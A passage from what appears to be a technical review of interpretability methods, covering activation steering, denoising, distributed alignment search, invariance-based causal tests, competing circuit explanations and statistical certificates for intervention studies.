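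Natural outputs also don't show how the model works out the answer. The intervention replaces one answer with another at layer 28, with only about three layers remaining, so it tests how the last layers turn an answer into a word rather than how earlier layers add four days to Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed outputs directly and leave intermediate steps to future work. They also leave open whether abstract concepts such as refusal have a similar geometry.

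### How much depends on the fit

Fitting the curve requires knowing the right answer to each question, the order of the answers, and whether they form a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs less of this information. It requires a list of possible answers but not their order. The researchers trained an encoder, a small network that compresses activations, to place two activations far apart if they lead to different outputs. They then searched for the path between two activations that is shortest when distance is measured after compression.

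They compared it with the other two methods on the same four tasks, using the chat version of the model:

| Task | Distance from natural outputs: straight line | Fitted curve | Learned path | Final probability of target: straight line or curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
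| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The fitted curve had almost no advantage over the straight line here, and on months and ages it did slightly worse. But neither method steered the model well. At the end of a weekday path, the target day had a probability of only 4.9%, and at 95% of the points along the path, the most likely next word was not a weekday. As Oozeer and colleagues point out, a path that hardly changes the output will look natural for that reason alone.

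These results suggest that the curve's advantage depends on the details of the set-up, but they don't refute the original experiment, in which steering along the curve did move the model from day to day. The two papers report very different values for the same method, such as 13.49 and 0.19 for straight-line steering on ages, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.

The learned path steered more strongly on every task, but it was more natural only when there were few possible answers. The comparison is uneven because the learned path replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the other two methods replaced only 64. Versions of the learned method that worked in the same 64 dimensions did not steer the model at all in the tests on weekdays and months. The weekday result also comes from only 49 different questions, each worded 21 ways.

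This measure ignores the order of the outputs, so a path can score well and still take a strange route. On months, the learned path scored better than the fitted curve but passed through only 50% of the months in between, compared with 82% for the curve. Oozeer and colleagues also trained the encoder on differences between outputs, so its natural-looking outputs are partly a result of that training and are weak evidence that the model uses the same route without intervention.

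### Steering a model's estimate of a mean

With weekdays, it is hard to say what the output halfway between two answers should be. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task where the right output is known exactly. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution and looked at its probabilities for the next number. After about 100 numbers, those probabilities closely match that distribution.

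The aim was to take activations from lists with a mean of 300 and steer the model's estimate to 500, while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Getting the mean right is not enough, because an equal mixture of two such distributions, centred on 300 and 700, also has a mean of 500 but has a standard deviation of 224.

For straight-line steering, Sarfati and colleagues averaged the last-layer activations for each mean and added half the difference between the averages for 700 and 300. When the output's mean reached 500, its spread was far too large. They then fitted a curve through the activations for several means between 300 and 700. Steering along this curve moved the mean to 500 and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

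They also trained a classifier (a probe) to recognise each of nine means and used the directions it learned as steering vectors. Steering in a single direction from 300 to 700 distorted the output in the same way as before. Changing direction gradually, by interpolating between the probes, preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Another experiment by Sarfati and colleagues casts doubt on whether the wide outputs are unnatural. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its output distribution widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its normal spread. The model therefore produces a wide distribution between the two means by itself when the evidence conflicts. The researchers fitted their curve to lists that never switch, so it leaves out such states. Straight-line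 steering fails to do what the researchers intended here, but whether its activations are unnatural depends on which lists count as natural inputs.

### Denoising a steered activation

Few concepts have a known order like weekdays or numbers. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for one by training a diffusion model on a billion activations from ordinary web text. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. Here it corrects a steered activation in four steps:

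1. Add the steering vector as usual, then rescale each coordinate to a standard range.
2. Mix the result h′ with random noise ε, so that z = (1 − t)h′ + tε. They set t to 0.5, which gives equal weight to each.
3. Remove the noise in 20 small steps, which move the activation towards ones that are common in web text.
4. Undo the rescaling and let the language model continue.

A larger t gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the steering.

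The correction can only be as good as the diffusion model, so Luo and colleagues generated 50,000 activations from pure noise and compared them with real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. For Llama 1B, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for their largest diffusion model, 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 0.22 for another set of real activations. For Llama 8B, the three distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60. The generated activations were closer to real ones than the autoencoder's reconstructions were, but the difference was proportionally much smaller in the larger model.

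Luo and colleagues then steered Llama 8B with 500 sparse-autoencoder directions, with vectors for three personality traits, and towards positive or negative sentiment. In each case, denoised steering expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. For an "evil" persona, for example, ordinary steering at strength 2 and denoised steering at strength 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, but the denoised answers expressed the trait more strongly.

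Denoising improved this trade-off, so it did more than weaken the steering, which a lower strength would also have done. Some of the garbled text that strong steering produces therefore seems to come from unnatural activations and not from the concept itself. Denoising helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation.

Denoising can also remove the effect that a researcher wants to test. Suppose a diffusion model has perfectly learned the distribution of the two coordinates from the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.95, and t is 0.5. On average, denoising then changes the common pair (1, 1) to about (0.81, 0.81) and the very improbable pair (1, −1) to about (0.22, −0.22). If the researcher had set the second coordinate to −1 to test whether it matters independently of the first, denoising would have removed most of the difference between the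 coordinates that the test relies on. When an effect disappears after denoising, it may have come from an artefact, or the network may really respond to the second coordinate but natural inputs rarely separate the two.

The diffusion model also handles each token's activation separately and has no information about the prompt, so it can't repair a mismatch between positions, such as an activation for "Louvre" in a sentence about the Colosseum. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together in future work.

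### Rewarding swaps that resemble natural activations

Denoising corrects an activation after the intervention. Grant and colleagues instead changed what DAS looks for. For each swap, they took natural activations that already have the values the swap should produce and averaged them to get a target, h_CL. They then added a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for ending up far from this target or pointing in a different direction:

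L = ½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h′, h_CL)

total loss = usual DAS loss + εL

The weight given to naturalness is set by ε. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The swaps that succeeded under ordinary DAS could therefore have succeeded with less divergence.

Grant and colleagues used the small ten-class network to test whether lower divergence is useful. They divided the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, ran DAS on one group, and tested the result on the other. Using a version of the new loss instead of the ordinary DAS loss gave higher accuracy on the other group. Divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in this accuracy, but lower divergence may not be the cause, since the two losses also reward different things.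 Grant and colleagues describe the settings as narrow and note that the loss discourages harmless as well as harmful divergence.

The target can also be poor, because an average of natural activations isn't always natural. In the three-unit network, the target for class A would be the midpoint, which the network does not assign to class A. A search optimised only for this target would remove the behaviour it was supposed to produce. Keeping the usual DAS loss in the total loss helps counteract this.

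### Steering strength and the size of the effect

A simpler way to stay near natural activations is to steer less. In October 2026, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested a formula for how much the output changes as the strength α increases. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart:

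KL divergence ≈ (α²/2) × V

The network's derivatives at the original activation give an estimate of how much one unit of steering would change each token's score. V is the variance of those estimated changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. The formula is second order in α, but it needs only the first derivatives of the scores and can be computed without running the model with the intervention.

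For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one unit of steering raises the first token's score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Then V is 0.25. At a strength of 1, the formula gives 0.125, and the exact divergence from the original distribution is 0.120. At a strength of 10, the formula gives 12.5, but the exact divergence is 4.3. Even in a system this simple, an estimate from derivatives at one point can be inaccurate far from that point.

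Shafran and Geva compared the formula's predictions with the effects of real interventions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 64 random directions and 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predictions closely followed the observed effects across this range, which is surprising given how nonlinear the layers are.

However, random directions are a fairly easy test of the formula. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions at a time, roughly 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. A random direction overlaps little with these, so even a strength of 128 may change the output only a little. Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more influence than random ones of the same length, so the formula may stop working at a lower strength for the vectors researchers actually use. It also predicts how much the output changes, but not which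 words become more likely.

For that, Shafran and Geva derived a first-order formula for the change in the total probability of words related to a concept:

change in probability ≈ α × √V × √(P(1 − P)) × C

P is the current probability of those words, and C is the correlation between being one of them and receiving a higher score. The third factor is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.1 when P is 0.01, so the same steering then has a fifth of the effect. In an experiment with 16,000 web texts, the effect was 84% smaller when √V was low and 95% smaller when the third factor was low. When C was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

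The same steering strength can therefore promote a concept strongly in one context and weakly in another, or even suppress it. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting a concept in one context and tested it in others. Its correlation C was at most 40% of the best local direction's, and less than 10% in early layers. A single steering strength that works on average may still do nothing or have the opposite effect in some cases.

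### Where fluency collapses

Shafran and Geva also had a language model rate the fluency of steered text at 11 strengths. While the score stayed at or above 0.8 out of 1, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. The share going to other tokens grew only at strengths of 10 or above, when fluency had fallen below 0.6. This shift was clearest in Llama and Mistral, while in Gemma and Qwen most of the added probability still went to the likely tokens even under strong steering. Steering in random directions gave the same pattern.

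Shafran and Geva conclude that fluent steering mainly promotes words the context already supports. But the 2.5% limit is generous, because Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and 2.5% of them is about 3,200, enough for very different continuations. The result shows that fluent steering rarely produces words that were almost impossible before, but such steering could still change the model's output considerably.

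The strength of 10 isn't a general limit either, because activations differ in size between models and layers. Luo and colleagues therefore measured strength relative to the length of the average activation. For positive sentiment in Llama 8B, ordinary steering at 1.2 times that length produced text as fluent as denoised steering did at 1.6 times.

Better steering alone doesn't show that an intervention has become more natural, because steering can also improve in other ways. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the directions to which the output is most sensitive, and did not check whether the resulting activations were natural. The median improvement in steering over ordinary probes ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while the probes' accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

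### Whether small interventions are more informative

These results suggest treating an intervention as small if the network's derivatives at the natural activation predict its effect. Within that range, the response reflects how the network behaves near its natural state. This resembles the test for a modest intervention in economics, except that researchers can check the prediction by running the network.

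In the network y = h₁ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂), for example, the derivatives at x = 1 correctly predict the effect of raising h₁ until h₁ passes 2 and activates the ReLU. A growing gap between prediction and result suggests that a hidden pathway may have switched on, but doesn't prove it, because the prediction also fails in the two-token example, which has no hidden pathway.

Fluency is a much weaker guide to this range. Some of Liu and Chen's planted pathways switched on barely beyond the natural range, and distance from natural activations failed to reveal them. Changing "he" to "she" leaves a sentence fluent. A researcher who raises the strength until the text starts to break down may have passed the useful range long before.

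Even when derivatives accurately predict the effect of steering along a direction, that doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction. In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, steering along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the output in exact proportion to the steering strength, so the derivatives predict the effect perfectly. Yet h₂ is zero on every natural input. Small interventions can avoid pathways that switch on only beyond a threshold, but the pathway through h₂ has no threshold. To detect such a pathway, a researcher also has to check whether the part of the direction that affects the output ever varies on natural inputs.

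## Tests for telling invariant mechanisms from correlations

A small intervention shows how a network responds near its natural state, but a relationship that holds there may still be only a correlation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward counts a relationship between two variables as causal if it is invariant under some range of interventions, meaning that it still holds when someone changes the first variable from outside. The range can be narrow. A spring's force grows in proportion to how far someone stretches it only until the spring deforms, but the relationship is still causal within that range.

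In the earlier network y = h₁ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂), for example, the summary "y = h₁" still holds when h₁ changes, provided h₁ stays no larger than h₂. The rival summary "y = h₂/2" fails under any change to h₂ alone. A claim of invariance is therefore incomplete unless it states the range of changes over which the summary holds.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into an algorithm, and they trace it back to Haavelmo's autonomy. The researcher needs a target Y, some possible causes, and data from several environments, meaning settings in which the variables behave differently. The algorithm has three steps:

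1. For every set of possible causes, including the empty set, fit an equation that predicts Y in each environment.
2. Reject the set if the coefficients or the spread of the errors differ between environments by more than chance would explain.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving set.

For example, suppose that X₁ affects Y, and Y affects X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1

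X₂ = Y + noise with variance v

In environment A, X₁ has variance 1 and v is 1. In environment B, X₁ has variance 3 and v is 4. With plenty of data, the researcher finds:

| Predictors | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 4 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Survives |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 | Rejected |
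| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Rejected |

Only X₁ keeps its coefficient, so the algorithm reports X₁. Predictive accuracy in environment A would have favored the equation with both predictors, which has half the error variance of the equation with X₁ alone. If the researcher applies that equation, with the same coefficients, to environment B, its error variance rises to 1.25, while that of the equation with X₁ alone stays at 1.

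If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable in the answer is a direct cause of Y. This is because the answer contains only the variables that all surviving sets share, so if the set of true causes survives, the answer includes only true causes. The guarantee requires that no environment changes the equation for Y, and the main results also assume that no hidden variable influences Y.

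The algorithm avoids false answers partly by often returning an empty one. This always happens with a single environment, because the empty set then survives. It also happens in the example if X₁ has variance 1 in both environments, because Y then has the same distribution in each, even though the noise in X₂ still changes.

Unlike the superexogeneity test, the method doesn't require a model of what changed between environments. The researcher can split one dataset into environments, but only by a variable that Y does not affect. If Y is a language model's refusal, the researcher can group prompts by topic but not by whether the model refused. Twenty possible causes already give over a million sets to test, so nobody can run the algorithm on all the neurons in a language model. It is better suited to a short list of candidate features.

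### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 for cases where nobody has a list of variables, such as images. The training algorithm has to learn a representation Φ of the input along with a classifier w that uses it. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the formal definition, in which Rₑ is the average loss in environment e:

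minimise the sum of Rₑ(w∘Φ) over all training environments,

provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every one of them

In the example above, Φ = X₁ meets the condition because its best coefficient is 1 in both environments, but Φ = X₂ doesn't because its best coefficient changes from 0.67 to 0.50.

A small change to the example makes IRM select the wrong variable. If the noise in X₂ has variance 0.5 in environment A and 1 in environment B, the best coefficient for X₂ is 0.8 in both, so X₂ also meets the condition. Predicting from X₂ gives error variances of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B, compared with 1 in both for X₁, so IRM selects X₂. In a third environment, where X₁ has variance 1 and the noise in X₂ has variance 4, predicting from X₂ with the same coefficient gives an error variance of 2.64, while X₁ still gives 1. Invariant causal prediction would have rejected X₂ because its error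 variance doubles between A and B.

The usual version of the method, IRMv1, is weaker still. It replaces the condition with a penalty for environments in which slightly rescaling the predictor would reduce the loss. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical, linear form of IRM can miss natural invariances even on simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

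*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results on versions of Colored MNIST, a task with handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. On one version, the losses were:

| Method | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian method | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| The paper's alternative to IRM, augmented Lagrangian method | 0.25 | 0.29 |
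| Oracle | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A model that always gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. The penalty version therefore seems to have become invariant by ignoring the image. An explanation's stability across environments means little unless the explanation also accounts for the model's behaviour.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Both methods above can work with data that nobody has deliberately altered, but researchers who study a network can intervene directly. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim to decide what such an experiment supports. For refusal, the levels are:

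- **Association:** a probe can predict from an activation whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing the activation changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked, a certain change to the activation would have made the model refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. For example, a probe may predict refusal because an earlier activation affects both the probed activation and the refusal.

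Getting from interventions to counterfactuals is easier in a network than in medicine or economics, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change, while a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments at once. Comparing the two runs answers the counterfactual question for that prompt and that change. It doesn't show that the activation is necessary, which depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, or that no other part of the network could have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues treat this last question, uniqueness, as a separate problem that more interventions of the same kind may never solve.

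They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language from a higher level than the method supported. In a typical example, a paper calls an activation patching result "the circuit" for a behaviour. The rate was highest in circuit-finding papers, averaging 64%. Abstracts had almost the same rate as other sections.

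There are several reasons to treat these figures as rough:

- Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 16% of those needed corrections.
- Seven language models repeated the classification, and their agreement on the level of a claim was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They may also share biases from similar training data.
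- The codebook put words such as "encodes" at the counterfactual level, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. It also ignored hedges such as "may". Recoding 12 claims that depended only on conventional wording lowered the rate to 47.0%.
- Joshi and colleagues did not publish the list of papers or select them by a formal sampling plan, so the rate may not represent the field.

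The study measures how readers could misunderstand a paper, not how often the paper's findings are wrong. It is decent evidence that researchers often word claims about natural mechanisms more strongly than their methods support.

### Several explanations for the same results

Even when a claim is at the right level, competing claims can pass the same test. For example, suppose a network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. It computes h₁ = a − b and h₂ = b − a, then outputs ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

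| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network outputs 1 when either hidden value is positive, and another is that it outputs 1 when either is negative. Both fit every row. To test which is right, a researcher can copy h₁ from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 1). The pair becomes (−1, 0) and the output is 0, as the first explanation predicts. No natural input produces that pair, so a rule against leaving the natural distribution would have prohibited this experiment.

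Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, removed parts of it in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as logic gates that were consistent with its activations.

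They also worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A perfect IIA therefore did not establish which algorithm the model used or which neurons implemented it.

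Larger networks had more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of these networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a separate experiment, training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding more gates made no clear further difference.

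The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits as different if one had a single extra connection. They accept that toy networks may not represent language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. As a partial check, they applied the search to the last layers of a larger image classifier and found 3,209 valid circuits.

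They also discuss whether an explanation must be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. This defence of non-unique explanations works for effect claims but is weaker for transfer claims, because explanations that make the same predictions on the tested inputs can make different ones on new inputs.

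*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a simple case in which only the first of two inputs affects a model's output, but the two are always equal in the data. An explanation that attributes the output to the second input can satisfy a formal definition of causal abstraction, but it fails when the inputs differ. One reader replied that the explanation should include the condition that the inputs are equal. The response was that this condition would make the explanation's predictions correct but would not make it a good account of the mechanism.

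### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A search for a hypothesised variable can also succeed because the search itself is too powerful. DAS rotates activations before swapping coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation becomes an arbitrary invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then match any network perfectly, on five assumptions:

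- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means that an activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute which inputs a swap combines, look up the output that the algorithm predicts, and insert an activation that produces that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, but not that any natural input produces it. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

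Experiments on the indirect object identification task suggest that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a variable inside the model records the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. With a linear map, only the fully trained 410-million-parameter model gave a nearly perfect match, and IIA during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

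The theorem does not apply to ordinary DAS, which allows only linear maps. But that restriction is justified only if the network stores the variable linearly, and the experiment can't test this assumption because its results are meaningful only if the assumption holds. Geiger and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the problem when DAS raised IIA in very wide networks with random weights.

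The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names absent from its training data, IIA was low. They conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests. Testing on new inputs is therefore one of the better checks against an overly powerful search, along with repeating the search on a network with random weights.

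### Statistical guarantees and what they cover

Most intervention studies report an average over some thousands of runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides guarantees for such averages, but only once the researcher has stated two distributions: the inputs and the interventions. If n is fixed in advance and each test gives a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is within this distance of the measured one:

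margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. This formula is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, so Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. One version accounts for how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in his experiments.

A test's result can depend on which interventions it uses, so agreement under mild interventions doesn't guarantee agreement under severe ones. Asiaee compressed a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then swapped neuron values between inputs in both versions and measured how often the two versions gave the same answer. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When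 the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, and no compression method reached 90%.

Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads all recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the original behaviour, and all could be certified at 90%. The certificate was accurate for each circuit but did not show which one was the mechanism. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity and identifying a causal structure. The recovery score is also capped at 100%, which hides overshooting, a possible sign of an artificial effect.

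Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with a set of rival explanations that all fit the ordinary data. Their method repeatedly runs an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It measures how far each intervention departs from the observed input, and stops when no permitted intervention within a chosen distance can separate the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention within that distance, including those that nobody ran. This distance limit serves as the range in Woodward's account.

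The method was tested on images of three coloured digits, in which colour and digit size always went together. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on similar images but mislabelled 26% of edits to a single digit, because they had learned colour and not shape. For networks built to be easier to audit, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. Across 1,728 runs, every certificate was correct when the true explanation was among the candidates.

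The condition about the candidates is important. In three networks, information about one digit bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. When the permitted interventions included changes to that unit, 97% of runs at the highest cost limit ended with a false certificate. All the candidates agreed about what the unit did, so the method never tested it. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. Random checks like these are essential in a language model, where nobody can list every possible explanation.

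### A test plan for one circuit

These results suggest how to test a claim about the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. The model should answer "Mary" after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The claim is that the heads' output carries the position of the repeated name, here second, and that later heads use this position to avoid that name. The output might instead carry the name itself, "John".

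The researcher replaces the heads' output with their output on another sentence and measures:

score = (preference for "Mary" before − preference after) / (2 × preference before)

A score of 0 means no change, 0.5 means no preference is left, and 1 means the model prefers "John" as strongly as it used to prefer "Mary". Both explanations predict the same result for the first replacement below, which checks that the heads matter at all. They disagree about the other two:

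| Replacement comes from | If heads carry position | If heads carry the name | Result against the position explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | Near 1 | Near 1 | Below 0.5, which also counts against the rival |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | Near 1 | Near 0 | Below 0.5 |
| "When Anna and Paul …, Paul gave" | Near 0 | Near 0.5 | Above 0.25 |

The researcher repeats all three replacements on four groups of prompts: those with the original sentence pattern, new patterns, new names, or an extra sentence before the last clause. They group the prompts by their text alone, without using the model's answers.

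**Sample size.** Testing three replacements in each of four groups gives 12 averages. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among them, with a margin of 0.05, requires 1,235 prompts per average. A result counts against the explanation only if the whole interval around the average is on the wrong side of the limit. The formula applies only to scores between 0 and 1, so the researcher clips values outside that range and reports how many there were.

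**Strength.** For the second replacement, the researcher also tests different strengths by setting the output to hₜ + α(hₛ − hₜ), where hₜ is the original output, hₛ is the replacement, and α is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.5. If the average score is below 0.5 at full replacement (α = 1) and exceeds 0.5 only at α = 1.5, the effect depends on going beyond the values taken from real prompts, which counts against the natural-mechanism claim.

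**Hidden pathways.** The second replacement should keep most of its effect when the researcher clamps later neurons to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did. If the score falls by more than half, the researcher should suspect a hidden pathway, although self-repair or the clamping itself could also be responsible.

**Random checks.** The researcher lists interventions for which both explanations predict the same result, then tests a random sample of them. For example, replacing the same heads' output at an unrelated word should change nothing. If both explanations are wrong about at least 5% of the listed interventions, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding an error, according to the formula given by Khanzadeh and colleagues. A single clear contradiction means that the researcher's set of explanations is incomplete.

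The researcher should also decide beforehand what each failure would mean. If the second replacement fails only on longer texts, the position explanation may still be right for short sentences, and the researcher should limit the claim to them. If the third replacement gives scores near 0.5 in every group, the position explanation is wrong even for the sentences that suggested it.

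## Tests of whether explanations hold on new kinds of input

An explanation may fit only the inputs that suggested it, so the test plan for the S-Inhibition heads uses new names, new sentence patterns and longer texts. Joshi and colleagues note that in causal inference, the study of when a conclusion from one setting holds in another is called transportability. Several groups have directly tested whether findings from probes, steering vectors, circuits and variables found with distributed alignment search (DAS) hold on new kinds of input.

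### Input shifts and activation shifts

Deployment mostly involves input shifts, where a network receives new kinds of input and nobody alters its activations. Patching and steering experiments involve activation shifts, where the inputs stay the same but an intervention moves the activations away from their natural values.

An explanation that holds on new inputs can still fail under activation interventions, and vice versa. Take the earlier network y = h₁ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂), with h₁ = x and h₂ = 2x, and suppose a researcher who has studied inputs from 0 to 10 summarizes it as "y = h₁". The summary still holds at x = 1,000, but it fails if the researcher sets h₁ to 3 in the run with x = 1. If the researcher sets h₁ to only 1.5 in that run, the summary holds, but it still fails on the new input x = −1. Both failures occur because h₁ exceeds h₂ by 1, so the ReLU outputs 1 and the summary is wrong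 by 1. An unnatural intervention can therefore expose a pathway that some new input will later activate.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

If a model answers correctly by computing a certain variable, its answers may become unreliable on inputs where it fails to compute that variable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

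| Task | What the model has to do | Variable inside the model | Input shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Give the name that appears only once in a sentence | Position of that name | Names in Chinese; reworded question |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price is between two limits | Whether the price is on the right side of each limit | New currency symbol; typos |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Template in Japanese; example cities all from one country |
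| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Position of the chosen option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passage; reworded question |

Huang and colleagues took the explanations from earlier research. They chose input shifts that lower the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points but leave the right way to do each task unchanged. Their test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The AUROC here is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

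Their first method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Use DAS to find the subspace that holds the variable, training only on prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a test prompt, and store its answer and the contents of the subspace.
3. Patch those contents into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Count how often the patched runs give the output that the explanation predicts. This share is the score.

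For example, suppose the test sentence is "Anna and Paul were working at the office. Paul decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Anna", the first name. The researcher patches the position variable into a sentence about Mary and John in which Mary is the giver. The model would normally answer "John", but it should now answer "Mary", again the first name. If it does so in nine of ten sentences, the score is 0.9. If the model had answered "Paul" while the variable still indicated the first position, the patched runs would not match its answer, and the low score would correctly predict an error.

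Value probing, their second method, needs no patching at test time. The researcher trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable's possible values from the subspace, then uses the probability it gives the most likely value as the score. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.97, the model has probably computed the position clearly, whereas 0.55 suggests that it hasn't.

Huang and colleagues compared both methods with two kinds of baseline, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its own output. A correctness probe is a classifier trained on activations from examples labelled right or wrong, whether or not those activations affect the answer.

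### Results by task

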